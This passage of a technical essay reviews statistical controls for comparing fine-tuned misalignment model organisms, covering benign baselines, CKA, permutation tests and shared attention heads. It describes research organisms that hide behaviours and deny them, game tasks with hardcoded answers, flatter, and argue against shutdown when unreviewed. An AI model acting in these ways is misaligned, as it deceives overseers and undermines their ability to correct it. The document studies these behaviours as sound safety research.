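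If the claim is that harmful data changes a layer more than harmless data does, the control should use the same training recipe but let the amount of change vary, because that is the quantity being tested. Matching the displacement at that layer would remove any difference the test could find. If the claim is about the kind of change, for example that it is concentrated in a few heads, the control should match the amount of change. Otherwise, a pattern that appears in every fine-tune that moves far enough from the base could look like an effect of the harmful data. The researcher can match the total displacement over all layers and compare how it is distributed.

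If the researcher trains a single benign run for longer than the organism and saves checkpoints, one checkpoint can match the organism in steps and another in displacement. With a decaying learning rate, though, the checkpoint at step 400 of a 900-step run hasn't had the same training as a 400-step run, so the step-matched control needs its own run. Scaling a finished LoRA update up or down also matches displacement and takes almost no compute, but it produces models that training might never have reached.

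A researcher who plots CKA against displacement for every benign checkpoint doesn't have to pick a single match. An organism that falls clearly below the benign points has a lower CKA than expected for its displacement. For small LoRA organisms that train in a few hundred steps, 19 benign runs are practical. For a large model with full fine-tuning they may not be, in which case the researcher can report the organism's score next to those of one or two controls, without a p-value.

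## When do several organisms agree more than their common base explains?

Most of those nulls test one organism against its base. A claim that several organisms changed in the same way needs comparisons between organisms, and there the shared base raises every score. Suppose the base's activation on some prompt is a vector $b$ of length 1. A medical organism and a financial one each add a displacement of length 0.2, at right angles to $b$ and to each other. The two changes have nothing in common, but the cosine between the organisms' activations is

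$$\frac{(b+\delta_A)\cdot(b+\delta_B)}{\|b+\delta_A\|\,\|b+\delta_B\|} = \frac{1}{1.04} \approx 0.96$$

Identical displacements would give a score of 1, displacements with no agreement 0.96, and exactly opposite ones 0.92, so the whole range is only 0.08 wide.

### Taking the base out

The simplest remedy is to subtract the base's activation from each organism's on each input and compare the resulting displacements. In the example, their cosine is 0, as it should be. A researcher can also compare the organisms' profiles, which list one number per head for how much that head changed. A profile contains no directions, so this works even if the coordinates have drifted, as long as each head, such as head 4 of layer 21, is still the same head in every model.

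Sometimes only raw scores are available. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the two organisms' cosines with the base, and $s$ their cosine with each other. If they share nothing but the base, $s = c_A c_B$. The agreement beyond that is a partial cosine:

$$r = \frac{s - c_A c_B}{\sqrt{1-c_A^2}\,\sqrt{1-c_B^2}}$$

In the example, both organisms have a cosine of 0.98 with the base. If their cosine with each other were 0.97 instead of 0.96, $r$ would be 0.22, and at 0.98 it would be 0.48. Scores rounded to two decimals are therefore nearly useless for calculating $r$.

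CKA is a cosine between two Gram matrices, so the formula applies to it too. At the last layer, Gain and colleagues' four models that translate from English had a CKA of about 0.6 with their base and about 0.96 with one another. Unrelated changes would have given roughly 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, between the models. $r$ comes out at 0.94, so the models changed in nearly the same way. The shared change could be specific to translation, or it could be something that any long fine-tune does to that layer, such as changing a few very large coordinates. Other fine-tunes of the same base, for example on summarising English texts, would help to distinguish these explanations.

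### Agreement that has nothing to do with the behaviour

Displacements can also agree for uninteresting reasons, most obviously because of the training data. The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of questions followed by an assistant's advice, so the three organisms trained on them may learn the same way of answering. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that steering with the average displacement produces text resembling the training data in format as well as topic. Given only the activation results, the paper's agent recognised misaligned data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six emergent-misalignment organisms.

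*Delta Activations* (2025) also describes each fine-tune by its activation shift from the base, and tests whether the training domain or the training settings affect that shift more. It clusters three fine-tunes from each of five domains. When the three models in each domain had different learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0004, the models still clustered by domain about as tightly as models trained with identical settings. A benign control for an organism trained on medical data should therefore be trained on medical data too.

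A shared trigger, like a shared format, can make organisms agree more than their common base explains. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five organisms with different faults, including sycophancy, laziness and arguing against being shut down. All five misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews the answers. They might agree on such prompts because each has learned to detect the missing review, regardless of how it then misbehaves. The controls always answer well, so they have no reason to detect it. A control trained to answer in rhyme on the same prompts would share the trigger without the misbehaviour.

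A shared random seed is another possible source of agreement, and it is easier to overlook. LoRA usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the first changes to the weights respond only to the input directions in $A$. Haseeb and Tahir used seed 0 for all three of their organisms. If that seed also set the starting $A$ matrices, the three updates began by responding to the same 32 random directions in each matrix, which could explain some of their agreement. Giving each organism its own seed removes this source of agreement.

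Some parts of a model may change under almost any training, whatever the data or seed. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) adapted a model to text-classification datasets by learning how much to strengthen or weaken each attention head. With 100 training examples and results averaged over ten seeds, most of the heads that changed did so for only one dataset. One of these attended only to the word "Phishing" in a dataset about websites. But two heads changed on several datasets. Switching off these two lowered average accuracy on four datasets from 70.7% to 66.8%, and doubling their output raised it to 71.7%. Two organisms could easily agree on heads like these without having any behaviour in common.

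Weight updates overlap in a similar way. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) analyses LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on 500 instruction tasks and reports that their updates share a low-dimensional subspace in every layer. If so, we should expect three organisms' updates to lie in a common subspace.

### An error in the base term

Subtraction can itself create agreement. Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, study this in biology, where researchers often subtract one reference gene's activity from that of all the others. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are independent, with variances $\sigma_X^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$. After $Z$ is subtracted from both $X$ and $Y$, the two differences have a correlation of

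$$\frac{\sigma_Z^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}\;\sqrt{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_Z^2}}$$

With equal variances this correlation is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the variance of $Z$ grows. In their simulations, rank correlations rose too, and a larger sample only made the estimate of the false correlation more precise. When they subtracted one randomly chosen gene from the rest in real gene-activity data from human airway cells, the average correlation between random pairs of genes rose from 0.02 to 0.59.

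For language models, $Z$ is whatever the subtraction wrongly puts into both displacements. On fixed text it normally puts in nothing. The base's activation has no sampling error, and the organism's activation is the base's plus a change, so the subtraction leaves exactly that change. The confound appears in less tidy cases:

- The researcher subtracts the wrong checkpoint. With the raw pretrained model in place of the instruction-tuned one, both displacements contain the whole effect of instruction training. If that effect is as large as each organism's own change, two unrelated organisms correlate at 0.5.
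- The base's value is an estimate. Suppose the profile records how much each head matters for a behaviour in the organism, minus how much it matters in the base, and both numbers come from a few sampled answers. The base's sampling error then enters every organism's profile.
- The researcher divides by the base's value, for example to express each head's change relative to the size of its output.

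When the base's value is an estimate, its error enters every organism's comparison with the base, just as a control group's error enters both comparisons in a clinical trial that tests two treatments against one control group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* gives the correlation between the two comparisons as $1/(1+k)$ when the control group is $k$ times as large as each treatment group. The correlation is 0.5 with equal groups and 0.1 with a control group nine times as large. A researcher can likewise reduce the shared error by sampling more answers from the base, or remove it by using a separate set of base answers for each organism.

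Division is the hardest of the three to notice. On a logarithmic scale, dividing by the base's value means subtracting its logarithm, so the same formula applies. If two organisms' changes are unrelated but vary as much across heads as the base's output sizes do, the relative changes correlate at 0.5 on that scale, with a rank correlation of about 0.48. Per-head CKA with the base has the same problem in every fine-tune, because a head whose output barely varies in the base gets a low score from a change that would leave a head with more variable output near 1. Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is close to zero. When Fukutani and colleagues also divided the same data by a second gene, the correlations had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.81.

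Fukutani and colleagues recommend partial correlation, which removes the part of each variable that the shared reference predicts. This works when the researcher knows the shared term, such as the log of each head's output size in the base, but less well when the shared term is an unknown sampling error.

### Three measures of agreement

Rank correlation uses the whole profile. The researcher ranks the $N$ heads by how much they changed in each organism. With $d_h$ for the difference between head $h$'s two ranks, Spearman's coefficient is

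$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Haseeb and Tahir's patching rankings of 368 heads correlate at 0.46, 0.58 and 0.60 for the three pairs of organisms. Depth alone can produce correlations this large. If two organisms agree only that every head in the later half of the layers changed more than every head in the earlier half, and the order within each half is random, the correlation is 0.75. Ranking the heads within each layer and averaging the correlations over layers removes this effect.

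Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-ranked heads in each profile. If each organism's top $k$ were a random draw from the same $M$ heads, two organisms would share $k^2/M$ heads on average. For the top ten of 368 heads that is 0.27, whereas each pair of Haseeb and Tahir's organisms shared seven. But $M$ should count only the heads that could plausibly reach the top, and nobody knows that number in advance. If only the 96 heads in six layers could, the expected overlap would be about 1. If any fine-tuning mainly changes the same 15 heads, it would be 6.7, close to the observed seven. The result also depends on $k$, so the researcher should fix $k$ beforehand or report results for several values.

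CKA between displacement matrices tests whether the organisms moved the same inputs in a similar pattern. With $D_A = Y_A - X$ and $D_B = Y_B - X$, the researcher centres both and computes debiased CKA as usual. Because CKA ignores rotations, the displacements can have a score of 1 without sharing a single direction:

$$D_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

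Both organisms push inputs 1 and 2 apart and leave the other two alone, so their Gram matrices are identical. But one moves the inputs along the first coordinate and the other along the second. If the claim is that the organisms moved in the same direction, a plain cosine between the two matrices is the better test, and here it is 0:

$$\cos(D_A, D_B) = \frac{\sum_i \delta_{A,i}\cdot\delta_{B,i}}{\|D_A\|_F\,\|D_B\|_F}$$

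Centring also removes each organism's average displacement, so the cosine between the two averages should be reported separately. CKA and the cosine are on different scales. If a shared error and the independent changes vary equally in every direction, the false cosine is 0.5 and the false CKA is 0.25, because CKA squares the correlations.

### The same statistic on benign fine-tunes

For fine-tunes of one base, none of these statistics has a fixed value that indicates no agreement beyond what the base explains. The matched null for each is the same statistic computed on pairs of an organism and a benign fine-tune, and on pairs of benign fine-tunes.

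| Statistic | What the null pairs must share with the organism pairs |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation of per-head change | The list of heads, the measure of change and any correction for layers |
| Overlap of the top $k$ heads | The value of $k$, and a top $k$ chosen separately for each model by the same score |
| CKA between centred displacement matrices | The inputs, the site and the base that the researcher subtracts |

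If the finding is an overlap among three organisms, the null is the overlap among three fine-tunes. If the researcher picked the layer or the value of $k$ with the highest agreement, they have to repeat that search for every null pair or trio. Gröger and colleagues make the same argument for calibrating the best match among many layers.

The null pairs should also cross domains when the organism pairs do. Three organisms, trained one each on medicine, finance and sports, form three pairs, and each pair crosses two domains. With one benign fine-tune per domain, there are three benign pairs and six mixed pairs (an organism with a benign fine-tune) that cross domains. The other three mixed pairs, such as harmful medicine with benign medicine, share a domain and belong in a separate comparison.

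Some invented rank correlations show how the groups fit together:

| Two organisms | Organism and benign | Two benign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | The same heads change under any fine-tuning |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.36 | The organisms share something that the benign models lack |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 | Each group shares something of its own |

The third row is a warning about authorship. If one language model wrote all the harmful answers and another wrote all the benign ones, the answers in each group would share their author's style. The organisms would then agree with each other more than with the controls for a reason unrelated to harm.

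The amount of change can also distort the comparison, because small changes are harder to measure and noise lowers correlations. Suppose the true correlation between profiles is 0.7 in both groups, but the profiles differ in reliability, meaning how well they correlate with profiles measured again on fresh prompts. If reliability is 0.9 for the organisms and 0.6 for the benign models, the observed correlations will be 0.63 and 0.42. Dividing each by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities, which is 0.9 for a pair of organisms and 0.6 for a pair of benign models, recovers 0.7. Alternatively, the researcher can compare organisms with benign models that changed by a similar amount.

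Kane and colleagues' controls would need such an adjustment before anyone used them for this. The controls were trained on the same prompts as the organisms, but the organisms' training sets also contained the harmful versions and were twice as large (about 7,200 examples against 3,600). Both were trained for five passes over their data, so the organisms received about twice as many updates.

Haseeb and Tahir trained a benign medical model but don't report its head ranking, so there is no benign baseline for their three correlations and overlaps.

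### Circuits that overlap across unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show how much overlap can arise without fine-tuning or any obviously shared behaviour. They studied circuits, the parts of a model that matter most for a task, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much swapping each attention head's or MLP block's activation would change the answer, and kept the top 10% of these components. A task's circuit was the set of components kept in at least half the examples.

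The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in either. Under the paper's main method, the circuits of two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. For comparison, two top-ten lists that share seven heads have an index of 7/13, or 0.54.

For most tasks, removing the task's own circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, which is the usual standard for calling a circuit causally important. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. On average, accuracy fell only 0.7 percentage points more when the task's own circuit was removed with one method of scoring components, and 5.4 points more with another. For circuits made of single MLP neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. So removing a set of components can do more damage than removing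 a random set, even if those components have no special connection to the behaviour under study.

Two differences limit the comparison with organisms. First, much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and only three were heads, one of which attended mainly to the beginning-of-text token. An index of 0.54 among heads alone is therefore more notable than a comparison with 0.56 suggests. Second, organisms trained on three kinds of bad advice have far more in common than addition has with science questions, so their baseline should also be higher.

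Li and Subramani report that circuits found by the two scoring methods for the *same* task overlapped by only 0.23, less than circuits found by one method for different tasks. Some components may therefore rank highly because of the method used. If one method is used to rank the heads of two organisms, this bias would affect both rankings, as well as those of their benign controls.

Overlap is much smaller when researchers count the connections between components. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for a range of language tasks this way and found median overlaps between 0.11 and 0.15. The two results are compatible because a model has far more possible connections than components, and two tasks can use the same head through different connections. Likewise, two organisms can share a changed head that does different things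 in each. Comparing the direction of the head's displacement in each organism is a better test of this than comparing its position in the ranking.

A shared pattern of change may also have little to do with what causes the behaviour. Across four models and six datasets, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found only a weak correlation between how much a part of the model changed and how much it mattered. Moving from one task to another hurt performance more when the two tasks relied on many of the same important components, so overlap in location was, if anything, a sign of conflict.

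### Counting training runs

A comparison of three organisms may involve 368 heads, thousands of tokens and three pairs of models, but it includes only three training runs. Using more tokens makes the measurements of these three organisms more precise, but gives no information about what a fourth run would look like. A claim about what harmful fine-tuning does needs that information because it applies to further runs.

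Treating heads as independent observations can make weak evidence look strong. With 368 independent heads, a rank correlation of 0.46 would be about nine standard errors from zero. But heads in one layer receive the same input, and many change together. Genes pose the same problem. *On the Choice and Number of Microarrays for Transcriptional Regulatory Network Inference* estimated that 4,298 genes in one collection of experiments carried as much independent information as about 15. The share of all pairs of experiments that were significantly correlated was 91% with a sample size of 4,298 and 2% with a sample size of 15. If 368 heads also amounted to 15 independent ones, a correlation of 0.46 would be less than two standard errors from zero.

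Variation between runs can be large. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) looked for the heads responsible for one task in six training runs of the same small model, which differed only in their seed. In one run, the method picked four heads in the first layer. In the other five, it picked heads in the last three layers, with only a few in common between runs. In one of those five, the choice was also less clear-cut. Switching off the run's own four heads lowered the task score from 0.53 to 0.27, but switching off the four first-layer heads picked in the other run lowered it to 0.25. Switching off random heads from the last two layers had almost no effect, but this is not a control for heads in the first layer.

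*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues on similar grounds that researchers shouldn't generalise from a circuit until they have found it in several runs. Seeds matter less for fine-tunes because they all start from the same weights, but researchers have to measure how much less for each recipe.

#### How small can the p-value get?

Testing a single organism at the 0.05 level requires at least 19 benign fine-tunes, because the smallest possible p-value with $m$ of them is $1/(m+1)$. With several organisms, the researcher can instead compute the average agreement among them, then reassign the labels "organism" and "benign" in every possible way and recompute it each time. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the true one, whose agreement is at least as high as the true labelling's.

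| Organisms | Benign fine-tunes | Labellings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

The first row is Haseeb and Tahir's design. Its p-value could not have fallen below 0.25, even if their benign model had ranked the heads in a completely different order. With three models in each group, the p-value reaches 0.05 only if the true labelling gives a more extreme result than all 19 others.

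The choice of statistic can double these minimum p-values. If the statistic is how much more models agree within groups than between them, and the groups are the same size, swapping the group labels gives a second labelling with the same result. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, for three models against three, and 2/70, or 0.03, for four against four.

Free relabelling is also wrong when each organism has a control from its own domain. Some labellings would then put the medical organism and its control in the same group, where they agree because they share a topic. That raises the null scores and makes a real effect harder to detect. The researcher should only swap labels within a domain. With three domains, this gives $2^3 = 8$ labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. With five domains, it is 1/32, or about 0.03.

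When only three domains are available, training with extra seeds helps. With two harmful and two benign runs in each domain, 12 in total, the labels can be assigned in six ways per domain and 216 ways overall, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005. The result would apply only to these three datasets. Kane and colleagues took 80 to 150 minutes on one H100 processor to train each of their 8-billion-parameter models, and at that rate the 12 runs would take 16 to 30 hours.

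Larger designs have too many labellings to try them all, so the researcher draws some at random and adds one to both counts, as for shuffled inputs. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the resulting p-value is exact if no draw repeats or is equivalent to another, which rules out the twins above. Many software packages leave out the added ones. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) estimates that this makes most published p-values too small by about $1/m$ for $m$ permutations. Some packages return a p-value of zero, which stays zero when multiplied to correct for multiple tests.

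### Do the organisms show the behaviour at all?

Organisms can't share a mechanism for a behaviour that they don't have, and developers' descriptions are not always a reliable guide. Kane and colleagues found this out with AuditBench, a published suite of models fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B to have hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess them. They wanted clean test cases for their own method, which looks for hidden behaviours by briefly training a small share of a model's parameters. They therefore screened 13 of these organisms first, with two criteria that they had registered in advance:

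- On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, the organism has to show it more than 50% of the time.
- Its rate has to exceed that of ordinary Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

Seven of the 13 passed.

| Passed | Failed |
|---|---|
| Scepticism about specific AI laws | Hidden messages about AI welfare in synthetic data |
| Withholding help that could harm animals | Agreeing with mistaken users |
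| Only favourable feedback for Anthropic researchers | Flattery |
| Invented references on AI safety | Reward functions with loopholes |
| Encouraging emotional attachment | Favouring Russian interests in policy analysis |
| Defending the dignity of objects | Self-promotion |
| Hardcoded answers to impossible programming tasks | |

Failing this check doesn't prove that training had no effect. AuditBench describes the Russian loyalty and the self-promotion as subtle, and the prompts or the judge may have missed them. Ordinary chat models also flatter users and give in to them, which makes a 20-point gap harder to reach. Still, a study that pooled all 13 organisms as having known behaviours would include six in which this check found no clear behaviour.

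The thresholds don't carry over directly to emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir's organisms gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time, below the 50% threshold, but their prompts came from outside the training domains and were not designed as triggers. In that setting, the difference between an organism's rate and the rates of the base and a benign control matters more than whether it reaches 50%. The researcher has to set the thresholds before looking at the agreement scores, because choosing them afterward to exclude organisms that disagree with the rest would guarantee a positive result.

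AuditBench could also supply a null comparison. Its organisms share a base and a training procedure, including training against confession, but their behaviours are largely unrelated. The agreement among them would show how much similarity the base and the procedure produce without a shared behaviour.

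## What has been found in emergent-misalignment organisms?

Most of the evidence that separately fine-tuned models change in the same way comes from three datasets of bad advice, which Turner and colleagues released in 2025 in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. The insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used earlier was awkward to experiment with. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, training on it made about 20% of GPT-4o's answers misaligned, but only 4.7% of those from the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Models trained on code also tend to answer ordinary questions with code, which is hard to judge for misalignment.

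The advice datasets consist of ordinary text. Turner and colleagues showed that a rank-1 LoRA is enough to produce broad misalignment. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), language models wrote the bad answers. Only the medical dataset came with matched good answers, but *An Emergent Mirage* has since added aligned answers for the financial one. Anyone who wanted a harmless control in all three domains therefore had to create some of the data, which may be one reason such controls are rare.

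The three organisms may misbehave in different ways, even when a judge finds about as many bad answers in each. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in how often they show each kind.

### A shared misalignment direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, compared organisms by a single direction in activation space. They computed each organism's misalignment direction by subtracting its average activation over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones. Adding this vector to a model's activations can induce misalignment, and removing it can reduce it. Directions from organisms trained on different datasets mostly had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.8, and a direction from one organism also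 suppressed misalignment in another.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data. Besides medical and financial advice, they used insecure code and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic datasets as coding tasks with the same content. These are the cosines between misalignment directions, averaged over layers:

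| Base | Two organisms | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
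| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The medical organism's direction is more similar to that of an organism trained on conversations expressing odd musical tastes than to that of one trained on the same medical content written as code. Much of the similarity between advice organisms may therefore come from the format of their training data. However, the code versions also produced about half as much misalignment, and having fewer misaligned answers makes the direction noisier, which could explain some of the low values.

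Li and colleagues also found a reason why advice organisms might move the same prompts. They measured how far each evaluation prompt lay from the centre of the training data in the base model's activation space. Organisms gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The three advice datasets lie close together in this space, so they should affect similar prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts.

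#### How much of the agreement is generic?

Raw cosines can also be high because a few directions in the residual stream carry most of the variance and show up in almost any difference between averages. Whitening removes this effect by rescaling the space so that ordinary activations vary equally in every direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the financial and sports directions for Qwen2.5-32B had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after. The highest whitened cosine between any two of the four datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice. Noise doesn't explain the low values, because directions from repeated runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another. All six pairs still had higher cosines than a direction unrelated to misalignment would give, so the organisms seem to share something, but much less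 than the raw values suggest.

The same study also has matched harmless controls for two of its four datasets, insecure code and medical advice. It trained models on insecure code and on secure code with the same recipe and measured their average displacement along two directions. The first runs from the instruction-tuned model towards the pretrained one. For every fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model, the displacement had a cosine of about 0.75 to 0.80 with this direction, whether the code was secure or insecure and whether training used LoRA or changed all the weights. Two displacements that each have a cosine of 0.77 with a common direction, and nothing else in common, have a cosine of about 0.6 with each other. A researcher who compared only the insecure-code models would therefore see strong agreement that was not caused by the code being insecure.

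The displacement of the LoRA trained on insecure code had a cosine of 0.11 with the second direction, the misalignment direction, while that of the LoRA trained on secure code had a cosine near zero. The part specific to the harmful data thus made up only about 1% of the displacement's squared length, so a similarity score for the whole displacement would mostly measure the generic part. All these models learned from a plain-text template without chat markers, which probably increased their common drift away from chat behaviour.

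#### Removing another organism's direction

Interventions help test whether the shared part matters, because removing a direction that two organisms share should reduce misalignment in both. Li and colleagues tried this on an Olmo organism trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code organism's direction raised it to 15.3%.

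In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removing the medical organism's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing the code direction or a random direction did not lower it. Soligo and colleagues' result still holds for organisms trained on similar text, but these experiments are evidence against a single misalignment direction shared by all organisms.

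#### Random adapters as a null

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied Turner and colleagues' three published organisms made from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After correction for a component common to all three, their activation shifts scored 0.90 on an index of directional similarity, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size.

The gap is large, but random adapters are an easy null to beat. Nadaf also measured the cosine between the first training step on a dataset and the change that would make misaligned answers more probable. It was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat, and 0.0000029 for a random direction. Even the first step on harmless chat therefore lines up with that change thousands of times better than a random direction does, and slightly better than the first step on insecure code.

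A later experiment in the same paper compared training on bad data from four domains with training on harmless data of the same size and spread. The bad data raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats on average, and the harmless data raised it by 115.2. When the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on the bad data and 1.0% after training on the harmless data. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore move an internal or indirect measure of misalignment nearly as far as harmful fine-tuning does, even when the model rarely gives misaligned answers. A score of 0.90 among three organisms has to be compared with scores from harmless fine-tunes to determine how much of it is related to harm.

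Nadaf's causal evidence is stronger. The paper identifies a small subspace in the base model before fine-tuning by giving the model the same answers to read after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Blocking this subspace in the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's content to the base model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But blocking the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the subspace may carry bad advice in general, not only its spread to new topics.

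### From directions to attention heads

Two organisms could share a direction in the residual stream and still write to it with different heads. Haseeb and Tahir therefore ranked individual heads in their three organisms, which they made from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Turner and colleagues' data. They did not use CKA or any other similarity score for this. Their ranking comes from patching:

1. Take 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Run the organism on both answers, average its activations over the answer tokens, and subtract the aligned average from the misaligned one. The mean over all 50 pairs is the organism's misalignment direction at that layer.
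2. Pick a layer at which to measure. They chose layer 23, where fine-tuning had moved the last prompt token furthest towards the direction in two organisms and practically as far as anywhere in the third.
3. Run the base on a prompt, but replace one head's projected output with the organism's at every prompt token.
4. Record how much this raises the cosine between the last prompt token's activation at layer 23 and the organism's direction. Average over prompts, and repeat for each of the 368 heads in the earlier layers.

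All of fine-tuning raised this cosine by only 0.07 to 0.09. On ten further prompts, patching in an organism's top five heads together recovered about a fifth of that rise for the medical organism and about half for the other two. A random set of five heads from the same layers recovered 3% to 5%.

Head 3 of layer 18 and heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 were among the top five in all three organisms. Haseeb and Tahir then reversed the patch to test whether the selected heads affect what the organisms write. Each organism answered nine new prompts, 16 times each, with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by the base's. For comparison, they repeated this with ten random sets of heads. Each set had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, but included none of the selected heads.

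| Organism | Misaligned answers, no patch | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

After the patch, the answers were at least as coherent as before, and the score on 30 easy mathematics questions changed by at most one, so the patch didn't just break the models. In two of the organisms, five of a model's 576 heads account for roughly three quarters of the misaligned answers.

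The evidence for the medical organism is weaker. Its selected heads lowered the rate by 10.6 percentage points more than the random sets did on average, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. Each selected set lowered it more than any of the ten random sets did, but with ten sets the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. We can't multiply the three p-values, because the selected sets share three heads and all the tests use the same nine prompts.

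### Is the overlap more than chance?

If each organism's top five were a random draw from $M$ heads, any given head would appear in all three lists with probability $(5/M)^3$. The expected number of such heads is therefore

$$M\left(\frac{5}{M}\right)^3 = \frac{125}{M^2}$$

The answer depends on which heads could realistically have ranked highest. The first row below uses all 368 heads, and the second uses only the 96 heads in layers 17 to 22, which contain every selected head. The last two rows are hypothetical.

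| Heads that could reach the top | Expected number in all three lists | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 368 | 0.0009 | 1 in 68 billion |
| 96 | 0.014 | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 | 1.25 | 6% |
| 7 | 2.6 | 52% |

Depth alone doesn't explain the overlap. If all the heads in layers 17 to 22 were equally likely to rank highly, three organisms would almost never agree on three of them. But the heads of a trained model are not interchangeable. If seven heads of this base responded strongly to any fine-tuning, harmful or not, and each run ranked five of them first more or less at random, the three organisms would typically share three heads. The figures of 0.0009 and 0.014 don't rule this out, because both were calculated as if every head in the pool were equally likely to rank highly. The rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.60 between the full lists don't rule it out either.

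The design plausibly favours a small set of heads. Heads just before layer 23 can write to it directly, and some presumably already write along the misalignment direction in the base model. Any training that makes such a head more active would raise its rank.

The three directions are also less independent than they look. Every organism read the same 50 pairs of answers, all of which the medical organism had written. Even the untouched base would give some direction for these pairs, reflecting whatever differs between the two sets of texts, including their style. Since the organisms are lightly trained copies of the base, their directions probably all resemble the base's. In that case, the three rankings measure each head against nearly the same target. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the pairs may favour the medical organism and that the direction may encode content or style. Drawing separate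 pairs for each organism, and computing the base's own direction as a check, would show how much this matters. (All three runs also used the same random seed.)

#### The benign model's missing ranking

Haseeb and Tahir trained a harmless medical model and applied one of their interventions to it. On ten pairs of fixed answers, they measured the model's preference for the misaligned answer, defined as the average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. Replacing the medical model's top five heads with the base's barely changed this preference, from −0.151 to −0.147.

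This suggests that harmless medical training didn't change these five heads in a way that affects the preference for harmful answers. But we can't tell from it which heads harmless training changes most. The same heads might well rank first in the harmless model, with their outputs changed in a different direction. These would then be the heads that change most when this base is trained on any advice dataset, which would explain why they rank first in all three organisms.

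Haseeb and Tahir report no head ranking for the harmless model, although they had what they needed to compute one. Ranking its heads by movement along the medical organism's direction would show whether harmless training pushes the same heads towards misalignment. Ranking them by movement along a direction computed from the harmless model itself would show whether the method picks these heads whatever the training data. No replication with other seeds or with harmless rankings seems to have appeared.

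### Swapping heads between organisms

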